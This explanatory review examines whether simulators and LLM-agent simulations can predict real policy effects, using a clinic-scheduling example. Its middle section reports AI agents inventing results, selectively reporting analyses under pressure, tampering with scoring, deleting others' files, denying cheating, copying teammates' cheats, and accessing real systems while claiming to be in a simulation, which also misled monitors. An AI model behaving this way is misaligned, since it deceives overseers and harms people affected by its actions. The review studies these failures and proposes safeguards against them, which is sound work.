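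The offline tests scored only the model, but programmers reacted to the model and the editor together. The final candidate had the best score of its training run on a set of 19 essential cases. In a live experiment with the existing editor software, however, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than before and kept 13% fewer of the suggested characters after 30 seconds. The team then kept the model but changed how the editor displayed suggestions. Dismissals were now 10% lower than under the old system, though this drop was not statistically significant once the team corrected for its 12 measures. The fall in kept characters was no longer significant either. The team also compared these users with a group that had the same model but lacked one of the new display settings, which stops ignored suggestions from reappearing. That setting alone cut dismissals by 22%.

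### Cars on a Tennessee highway

Public systems are harder to experiment on, and the real-world results are harder to interpret. Traffic on a crowded highway often moves in waves because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can dampen the wave behind it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes controllers that were trained to do this in simulation and then used in the largest field test of its kind.

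The test took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a team of more than 60 researchers sent out 100 partly automated cars during five morning rush hours. Some of the cars' controllers came from machine learning and others from mathematical models of traffic. Nearly 300 cameras along the road recorded the surrounding vehicles.

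*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes simulations from the same line of research, in which the controller drove 10% or 4% of 200 vehicles. Energy savings were smaller when it drove fewer cars and when other drivers could change lanes, because they could move into the gap it left. The project aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports a real-world saving of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. The original post reports simulated savings of up to 20% for all drivers in the most congested traffic.

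The two figures are similar but measure different things. The real one covers traffic near the controlled cars, where the effect should be greatest, and does not show how much energy the whole highway saved. Nobody measured the fuel used by every passing car. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the project's estimates rely heavily on models that calculate energy use from how a vehicle moves. Researchers tested those models directly with real vehicles on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. It is harder to know what traffic would have done on those five mornings without the controlled cars. The highway test is therefore good evidence that controllers trained in simulation can work safely among real drivers, but weaker evidence about the size of the benefit.

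An earlier experiment used a small physical model of a roundabout. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports that a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. Adding this noise is again a form of domain randomisation.

### Calls to mothers in India

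The real case closest to the clinics' reminder calls comes from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many eventually stop listening. A live call from a health worker can get them to listen again, but the charity can call only a small share of the women each week.

Mate and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, used a simple model to choose which mothers to call. In the model, a mother is either engaged or not in a given week, and her chance of being engaged the next week depends on her current state and whether she gets a call. The researchers estimated these chances from past records, pooling mothers with similar behaviour because each had few records. The algorithm then ranked mothers by how much a call should improve their future engagement, rather than by how likely they were to drop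 out, since some would drop out even if called.

The real test included 23,003 mothers and lasted seven weeks. One group received calls chosen by the algorithm, one received the same number of calls in a fixed rotation, and one received no live calls. The algorithm reduced drops in engagement by about 30%. Because the first two groups received the same number of calls, the trial could separate the effect of the algorithm's choices from the effect of the calls themselves.

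The model left out nearly everything about the mothers' lives, but it only had to rank the mothers well enough to decide who should get a limited number of calls. The trial measured whether they listened to the messages, so it does not show that their health improved. Seven weeks is also too short to show whether mothers would tire of the calls.

### Epidemic projections that expired

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several research teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same sets of assumptions, such as high vaccination combined with a more contagious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton et al., 2023) later scored nearly 1.8 million of these projections.

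A projection can fail because its assumptions don't come true, or because the model is wrong even when they do. In one evaluation that separated the two, scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected virus variant invalidated them. While the assumptions held, a combination of all the models was more reliable than any single one, and its uncertainty intervals contained the real outcome about as often as intended.

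This is encouraging for forecasts a few months ahead, but it is only indirect evidence about policies. If vaccination turned out to be high, only the projections for high vaccination could be compared with what happened. A model could therefore score well on the scenario that occurred and still be wrong about how many lives the vaccinations saved.

### Two forecasts of something new

Two economic forecasts come closer to a test of what the clinics need, because each concerned a choice people had never had before. The first was for BART, the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters before it opened and estimated how they weighed time and cost when choosing how to travel. In the simplest form of his model, each option i has a score Vᵢ, and the share of people who choose it is

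Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

Suppose each minute of travel lowers the score by 0.04 and each dollar lowers it by 0.5. A 30-minute drive that costs $2 scores −2.2, and a 60-minute bus ride that costs $1 scores −2.9, so 67% drive and 33% take the bus. If a new train takes 50 minutes and costs $2, it scores −3.0, and the formula predicts that 23% of commuters will take the train, 51% will drive and 26% will take the bus. The formula can make this prediction before anyone has ridden the train because its weights for time and money come from choices people have already made.

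McFadden (2001) recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that his team forecast that 6.3% of commuters would use BART. The real share was 6.2%. The official forecast, from a conventional model of travel between districts, had been 15%. McFadden acknowledged that some of this accuracy was luck. Even in a survey of 1,000 commuters, a share of 6.2% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so nobody could expect to come within 0.1 points. A known weakness of the simple formula is that it assumes a new option takes the same proportion of people from every existing one. In the example above, the train takes 23% of both drivers and bus passengers, although bus passengers may be more willing to switch.

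The second forecast concerned PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government introduced it in randomly chosen villages first. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) modelled how parents decide about schooling and having children. It fitted the model only to families who had not yet received payments, predicted the programme's effect, and compared the prediction with the experiment's results.

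Todd and Wolpin's data included no school subsidy, but the wages children could earn varied. A child who attends school gives up a wage, so a payment for attendance should affect the family's decision much as a lower wage would. The predicted effects were similar to the experimental ones. Todd and Wolpin made the prediction after the experiment, which is less demanding than forecasting in advance, but they did not use the results for subsidised families to fit the model. They also used the model to propose larger payments for older children and none for the youngest, most of whom attended anyway. The model predicted that this schedule would increase schooling for about the same money, but the experiment could not confirm this because no village had tried it.

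The clinics could use the same approach to forecast the effect of a travel voucher they have never offered. If each extra dollar of fare lowers attendance by half a percentage point, a $10 voucher should raise it by about 5 points for patients who pay at least that much. This assumes that patients with expensive journeys are otherwise similar to those with cheap ones, and that patients respond to a voucher as they would to a lower fare. If waits have hardly ever varied, the clinics can't use their records to forecast the effect of overbooking in this way.

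### Evacuation drills and news feeds

A simulation can also change what an institution does even when nobody knows whether its predictions are right. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with Carnegie Mellon University's emergency planners. The planners rejected the first version, in which 100 AI agents spread rumours online, because they had no way to check it. They preferred to simulate the university's annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch.

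By April 2025 the simulation had 3,000 agents, and the planners used recordings of it to train volunteers. At the real ceremony in May, more than half the people were family and friends. The worst crowding occurred near the family seats, where students went to find their relatives. The simulation had contained no families, so the training recordings had missed the main cause of congestion. The researchers then added families and enlarged the simulation to 13,000 agents, and the planners judged that it matched the ordinary movement of the crowd.

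They next simulated emergencies. Moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit cut the time it took 80% of people to leave by 23%. The university adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible. No emergency occurred, so nobody has checked the evacuation results against a real one. How people leave a graduation ceremony is also poor evidence of how they would flee a bomb threat. The project's clearest benefit was that the simulation's visible gaps led experienced planners to explain what was missing.

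A November 2026 simulation of social media has been partly checked. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users a feed of 40 real posts at each of 20 steps. They compared three ways to increase engagement with reliable news: adding news posts, moving them to the top of the feed, and showing them as if celebrities had posted them. Moving two posts to the top worked best by far, producing 1.62 interactions with news per step, compared with 0.36 for adding four posts without moving them, 0.35 for the celebrity version, and 0.03 for an unchanged feed.

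Only the results for adding posts can be compared with a real experiment, a published study of YouTube users. In that study, the share of attention that went to news rose by 1.36 points for each percentage point of extra news in the feed. The simulated figures were 1.33 when the researchers added two posts and 1.11 when they added four. The four-post version is the closer match to the YouTube experiment, because it raised the share of news by 10 points, compared with 12 on YouTube and 5 in the two-post version. Its simulated effect was 18% smaller than the real one. The comparison is also inexact because the YouTube study measured which videos people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

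The main finding, about moving posts to the top, has not yet been checked. In the unchanged feed, 70% of the agents' interactions were with the first three posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but language models have a separate tendency to favour certain positions in a long text, and the researchers caution that this tendency may have inflated the effect. They recommend making the next predictions before running the human experiment.

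### What the successes have in common

In the clearest successes, the records already contained variation in whatever the new policy would change. Taobao created that variation by ranking products at random. Commuters around San Francisco faced different travel times and fares, and Mexican children could earn different wages. The modellers also had good reason to think that people would respond to the new policy as they had to the old variation. Lucas's criticism of economic models applies less strongly here, because people value a faster journey for the same reasons before and after a railway opens.

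Several successes also required only a ranking. ARMMAN needed to know which mothers to call, and Taobao needed a better order of products. Neither had to predict the size of the benefit, because a live comparison would measure it. Among studies that did compare predicted and actual sizes, accuracy ranged from McFadden's near-perfect forecast to the 10- to 30-fold errors in *PAARS*.

The outcomes also arrived quickly. A shopper buys within minutes and a traffic wave passes within the hour, so people have little time to change their habits the way the clinics' patients would. The Mexican forecast shows that slower decisions can be predictable too, but that forecast required a detailed model of why parents make them.

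These common features are only suggestive, because failed projects may have had them too. Some failures are published, such as the teaching policies whose simulated gains vanished with real students, but a company that finds its simulator useless has little reason to write a paper about it. If 20 teams each tested a worthless simulator on three past experiments, each team would have a one in eight chance of correctly predicting the direction of all three effects by luck, so two or three teams would have a perfect record to publish.

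Ordinary trials suggest how large this bias can be. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined trials of small changes meant to influence behaviour, such as reworded letters and reminders. The average trial in academic journals raised the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points across all 126 trials by two US organisations that run such trials for governments. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. Simulation studies could easily have a similar bias, especially when the company that built the simulator also decides whether to publish.

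Testing a simulator against a whole archive of past experiments leaves less room to select favorable cases. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) and *AlignUSER* (2026) both use 55 past live tests from a food-recommendation platform, and the first gives its simulated users only information from before each test. Such comparisons work best if the archive includes every test the company ran, whatever the result. Gong and colleagues come closest to reporting both failures and successes in full. They plot the live results of 20 of their 24 Copilot candidates, 18 of which they never released, and explain that they stopped the other four experiments early, mostly because users were clearly worse off.

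## Can the agent be trusted to run and report its own experiments?

Companies choose which of their experiments to publish, and an AI agent makes similar choices every time it tests a policy. The clinics' agent picks the simulator, the outcome, the time span, the number of runs and the results it reports. Suppose it tests the schedule that books 250 patients for 200 slots, and the crowding simulator is correct.

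| Choice | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Fixed absence: attendance rises from 160 to 200 | Crowding: attendance rises from 160 to 175 |
| Outcome | Patients seen each day rise from 160 to 175 | The share of booked patients who are seen falls from 80% to 70% |
| Time span | First two months, before absences rise: 200 attend | First year: 179 attend on average |

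If the agent decides when to stop based on its results, more runs give it more chances to find a false effect. If it simulates a change that has no effect in ten equal batches, tests for a significant difference after each one, and stops when it finds one, it will get a false positive about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Choosing which outcomes to report can make false positives even more likely. If the agent measures 20 unrelated outcomes of the same useless change, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. This is the winner's curse again, except that the agent is now choosing among analyses of one policy.

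Even an honest agent's results can depend on how it chooses to measure something. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. For some questions, a single choice like this explained up to 95% of the variation between agents. The choice can also depend on the underlying model. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one kind of statistic, and all of those running on Claude Opus used another. A clinic manager's choice of model may therefore affect how the agent measures outcomes, without the manager realizing it.

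### An automated social scientist

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) describes a system that can carry out a simulated experiment from hypothesis to analysis. The system ran on GPT-4, an older model, but its design is still a good example of how to limit an agent's choices.

A user types in a situation, such as two people bargaining over a mug. The system proposes an outcome (whether they make a deal) and possible causes (the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug). It writes these as a structural causal model, in this case a single linear equation. The model determines most of the later steps. Because each cause has to vary, the system simulates a conversation for each of the 405 combinations of nine budgets, nine minimum prices and five degrees of attachment. It then asks whether the buyer and seller made a deal in each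 conversation and fits the equation to the answers.

| Situation | Effects found | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a mug | The chance of a deal rose by 3.7 points per dollar of the buyer's budget. It fell by 3.5 points per dollar of the seller's minimum and 2.5 points per step of attachment | |
| Bail hearing for tax fraud | Each past conviction raised bail by $522 | The defendant's remorse; how many cases the judge had heard that day |
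| Interview for a job as a lawyer | Passing the bar exam raised the chance of an offer by 75 points | The applicant's height; the interviewer's friendliness |
| Auction with three bidders | Each dollar of a bidder's budget raised the price by 29 to 35 cents | |

The system proposed the hypotheses for the first two situations, and the researchers chose them for the others.

Even with this much structure, the bail result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. When they let the effect of each cause depend on the others, past convictions no longer had a significant effect, but the combination of remorse and the judge's caseload did. The paper's results section calls the effect of remorse unclear, but its introduction states that remorseful defendants got lower bail.

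Manning and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the 12 effects without running any simulations. It got the sign right for 10 of them, but its predictions were on average 13.2 times as large as the simulated effects, or 5.3 times as large without the largest overestimate. The sign is probably easier to predict because it often follows from common knowledge, such as that a buyer with more money is more likely to buy. The size depends on details that people rarely write down, such as how far a seller will lower the price during a short conversation.

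In the auction, simulation made GPT-4's predictions of the final price more accurate. Its direct guesses had a typical error of $93, when the average price was $187. The error fell to $39 after GPT-4 saw the equation fitted to the other auctions. Calculating the price from the equation gave an error of $27, and auction theory, which predicts that the price will equal the second-highest budget, had an error of $11. The equation could have matched the theory if it had included the second-highest budget as a cause, but nobody had chosen that variable.

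The researchers did not repeat the experiments with real people, so these figures measure agreement only with GPT-4's own simulated people. They still suggest a risk for the clinics, because an agent that skipped the simulation and wrote down the results it expected could produce a plausible report, with effects in the right direction but of the wrong size.

### Pressure for a result

Agents sometimes invent results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, saw this in early trials and added an AI auditor that read the complete record of each run. They then ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and quantity to estimate. On a dataset from US election surveys, even the analyses that passed the audit differed on the direction of the effect.

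The researchers also varied the instructions. Some agents got neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and others were told to look for support for it. The strongest version of that last instruction encouraged agents to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. Depending on the dataset, agents given this version reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told that the hypothesis was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible made much less difference.

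The auditor rejected 53% to 57% of the runs by agents told to look for support, and 21% to 23% of the runs by the other agents. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. An auditor that judges one analysis at a time can't tell whether the agent chose it for its result, unless the record includes the analyses the agent discarded.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had newer coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) each analysed the same data 20 times with neutral instructions and another 20 times with instructions to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

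| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Reports that concluded in its favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its conclusions reversed. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, Claude Code specified in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under pressure, it did so in only 8. But at least 6 of those 8 runs also reported support, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. A rule offers little protection if the agent can both write it and decide how to apply it. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the answer depended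 on which summary it used, then used the more lenient one.

Human analysts also disagree with one another. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared human and AI analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI analyses found that they do. But a human team may need weeks for one analysis, while an agent can produce dozens in an afternoon and report the one its manager hoped for. The manager can reduce the pressure to do this by asking whether overbooking helps instead of asking for evidence that it does.

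### Agents that cheat

Some agents go beyond favourable choices and cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and counts actions such as tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

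Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model's developer doesn't predict its cheating rate well, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, an agent that tests 100 schedules has a 55% chance of cheating at least once, assuming that the rate carries over and the runs are independent. It could, for example, edit the simulator so that every patient attends. The schedule tested in that run would then get the highest score, so a search that keeps the best result would select it.

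The tracker's 62.8% rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is an average over Gray Swan's scenarios. A policy simulator may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat, so the model could falsify a larger or smaller share of its simulated experiments. Efroni (2026) also warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that cheating is hard to measure because both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. Even an agent with a low rate could report selectively, since it can leave out unfavourable results for the 250-patient schedule without tampering with anything.

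Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. CyberScoop reports that the models did not acknowledge the cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. If the clinics run several agents that share their results, catching one agent's cheat may not stop the others from cheating.

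### Conduct in tests and in use

An agent that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the four gaps from robotics to agents built on language models. Real users make typing errors or write in other languages (observation), real software offers confusingly similar tools (action), requests time out (transition), and delays and fees matter as well as correct answers (reward). For example, if the clinics' booking system times out, an agent that has only practised with instant replies might repeat the request and book the patient twice.

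The paper is mostly a research agenda, but it gives figures for one observation gap. When users switched from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for agents using GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for agents using Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in a Chinese value where the software expected an English one, an error that English-only tests would have missed.

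Developers often test agents on simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how closely these users resemble people. They had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

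The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to be polite, supply all the details at once and tolerate mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. A prompt based on the study's findings made the simulated customers more human in some ways but lowered the overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

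Automatic scoring was also a problem, because it often disagreed with people's judgments. The benchmark checks whether the final database matches the expected one. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants were playing a role, so real customers might differ from them.

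The agent could also get a favourable result by choosing which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent that phones patients could therefore do well in simulation but serve some patients badly.

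Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

The gap between tests and use is most serious when an agent's actions in a supposed test have real effects. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each case, the instructions for a security exercise stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

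Anthropic first concluded that the models had acted on real systems apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it called that claim too strong, because the claim relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

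The models differed in how they treated the evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. Anthropic re-ran it from several points with stronger hints that the systems were real. It then acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most re-runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

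In a simulated copy of one incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

Such incidents seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. The models had also been told to carry out attacks, and they ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's released products. But a clinic agent could do harm without biased reasoning or recklessness. Its simulator may accept the same commands as the real booking system, and the agent's job includes trying bad schedules. If someone connects the simulator to the live system by mistake, a test of the 250-patient schedule will send appointments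 to real patients.

The clinics therefore have to enforce the separation between the simulator and the live booking system technically, instead of relying on the agent to tell which one it is using. The simulator should run on computers that cannot reach the live system, and the agent that searches for schedules should not have a password for that system. Simulated patients should have invented phone numbers, so that a misdirected call reaches nobody. A separate account that the searching agent can't use should make approved changes.

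Staff also need to test the barrier. Before each search, they can try to reach the live system from inside the simulator and cancel the search if they succeed. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but that isolation was supposed to be in place already. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

### Plans, logs and a separate evaluator

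Managers can remove most of the agent's freedom to choose how it analyzes results by fixing a plan before the search. For the clinics, the plan might require both simulators, a full simulated year and 1,000 runs of each schedule. It might allow a new schedule only if, in both simulators, at least five more patients are seen each day and the share of booked patients who are seen falls by no more than 2 percentage points. The 250-patient schedule would pass in the fixed-absence simulator, but the clinics would reject it because the share seen in the crowding simulator would fall from 80% to about 72% over the first year.

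A date on the plan does not prove that the agent wrote it before running the experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can normally register a plan before they collect data, but anyone can run a released language model repeatedly and then revise the analysis. It proposes registering the plan for a model that does not exist yet. Similarly, the clinics could commit to testing the forecast on next month's appointments. For simulated results, the managers should write the decision rule themselves before giving the agent access to the simulator.

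A complete log shows how many schedules and analyses the agent tried, including those it abandoned. The simulator should write the log automatically, where the agent cannot edit it, because an agent that cheats may not report it. Bertran and colleagues also want the exact prompts disclosed, which would show whether a manager had asked for a particular answer. Logs from many runs can also be compared. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) argues for checking individual choices across runs, as well as whole analyses, to find which questionable options keep recurring. People should read these logs, but other searching agents probably shouldn't, because Vaid's agents readily copied cheats.

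The evaluator should be a person or an agent that took no part in the search. It should test the proposed schedule on a clean copy of the simulator, following the plan, and report every outcome the plan lists before reading the searching agent's explanation, which can mislead. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

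An evaluator can catch tampering, selective reporting and invented results, but it can't correct a simulator that leaves out a causal effect, such as that of long waits.

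## How can one check a simulator before relying on it?

How thoroughly someone has to check a simulator depends on the decision. Under the managers' plan, the share of booked patients who are seen may fall by no more than 2 percentage points, so booking 250 patients is acceptable only if absence stays at or below 22%. Each point of overbooking may therefore add at most 0.08 points of absence. For this decision, the simulator has to be very accurate about how patients respond to crowding, but its accuracy about most other things hardly matters.

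The decision to call every patient depends less on the simulator's accuracy. The simulator predicts 20 extra patients a day and the plan requires five, so the decision would be right even if the simulator overstated the gain fourfold. The simulator only has to support the claim that calls help, whereas for overbooking it has to estimate the size of the harm.

The managers also have to decide which patients the claim must hold for. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, the calls could fail completely for that group and the clinics would still gain about 18 patients a day. Checking the simulator only on average attendance would not reveal this failure.

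### Matching the checks to the risk

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes matching the amount of checking to the risk when AI models produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first defines the question and the model's "context of use", meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will be considered. It then rates the risk by combining the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Finally, it plans checks that suit the risk, carries them out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

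The first two rows of this table are the FDA's own examples, and the other two apply its method to the clinics.

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence of error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding, without other evidence, which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |
| Checking the volume in vials of a drug, when staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
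| Choosing which reminder wording to test in a randomised trial | Low | Low | Low |
| Moving every clinic to 250 bookings without a trial | High | High | High |

In the vial example, the manufacturer lowers the risk by measuring some vials, without improving the model. The clinics could likewise lower their risk by requiring a trial before any large change. However, the ratings depend on expert judgement, and a manager who wants to avoid work could rate the consequences of overbooking as low.

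The FDA took the main concepts in its document from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, which are easier to test than patients' reactions. The document does not cover clinic scheduling and is not binding. It was a draft in January 2025 and was still awaiting finalisation in mid-2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. FDA (2026) announced ten principles of good AI practice in drug development, which it shares with the European Medicines Agency. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the FDA also plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

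### Plausible behaviour

The weakest test is whether the simulated patients behave believably. Staff who read a few hundred simulated conversations can find obvious faults, such as patients who turn up at a closed site, but they can't tell whether a policy would have the right effect.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, explain that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. They add that interventions often work by changing people's surroundings, which a simulation made only of conversations may leave out. If the clinics' simulator includes patients' conversations but no queue, overbooking cannot lengthen anyone's wait, and the conversations will sound just as natural. Before running the simulator, staff can list the steps from the policy to the outcome (more bookings, longer waits, lower expectations, more absences)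 and check that it includes each one.

Researchers have relied heavily on whether a simulation seems believable. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted with one another. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, including 15 that used no other kind. In these checks, someone judges whether the agents seem human, or whether the results resemble a familiar pattern such as an echo chamber. In some studies, the judge was also a language model. A familiar pattern is weak evidence because the model may be reproducing something it read about in training.

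About half the studies also compared their results with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over older simulations. But many of those comparisons did not address the simulation's purpose. For example, a realistic writing style in simulated posts is little evidence that the simulation can show how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share. Larooij and Törnberg propose that a check must at least address the simulation's purpose, use data from real people, and cover several runs, varying the important settings somewhat where feasible. One person classified the 35 studies, so a second reader might change some of the counts, but probably not the general picture.

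### Fit to past data

A simulator that cannot reproduce ordinary days at the clinics is unlikely to be much use for unusual ones. Reproducing ordinary days is only modest evidence that a simulator will be reliable for unusual ones, because the fixed-absence and crowding simulators fit the past equally well but give different predictions for 250 bookings.

The comparison should include how much people differ as well as what they do on average. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half explicitly checked the variation in behaviour. Most of those that did found less variation than among people. In one number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same answers as human players (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than they did.

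Too little variation among simulated people can make a forecast wrong even when the average is right. Suppose real patients tolerate waits spread evenly between 10 and 70 minutes, with an average of 40. If the wait is 30 minutes, a third of them leave. If every simulated patient tolerates exactly 40 minutes, nobody leaves at 30 minutes and everyone leaves at 41. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers whose simulations have too little variation limit their claims to broad patterns. They also accept that some questions, such as those about averages, may need less variation than others.

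### A change that should do nothing

Staff can also give the simulator a change that should have no effect. They might swap two sentences in a reminder without altering its meaning, or rename a clinic from "Site 3" to "Site C". With 10,000 simulated patients in each group, chance alone would usually produce a difference in attendance of less than about 1 percentage point. If swapping the sentences changes attendance by 3 points, staff should not trust a 2-point improvement from a new wording.

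This test is easy to run and needs no real-world results. It is particularly useful for language models, since Li and Tao warn that small changes in wording, memory or the order of events can alter a simulation's conclusions. But a simulator that never responds to any change would also pass, so staff also need to test a change that certainly matters, such as moving every appointment to five in the morning.

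Testing a simulator with a null change can't reveal a cause that the simulator leaves out. The fixed-absence simulator assumes that overbooking has no effect on absence, and the test would catch this only if someone already knew that it does.

### Past changes with known results

Held-out interventions are a much better test. These are real changes from the past whose results the builders did not use. Suppose the clinics have 12 of them, including new reminder wordings, later opening hours and a different booking website. The simulator correctly predicts whether attendance rose or fell for 9 of the 12. The probability of getting at least 9 right by tossing a coin is

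(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² = 299 / 4,096 = 7.3%.

The four numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get exactly 9, 10, 11 and 12 right. A score of 75% is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the 95% confidence interval for the simulator's accuracy on changes like these runs from 43% to 95%. The clinics would need about 23 past changes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a simulator that is right 75% of the time from random guessing, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

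Coin flipping is also a weak baseline. If 9 of the 12 changes raised attendance, predicting a rise every time would also get 9 right. The winner's curse applies here too. If the predictions of five simulator versions are random and independent, the best version has nearly a one in three chance of getting at least 9 right. Once the team has used the 12 changes to choose a version, it needs new changes to test that version.

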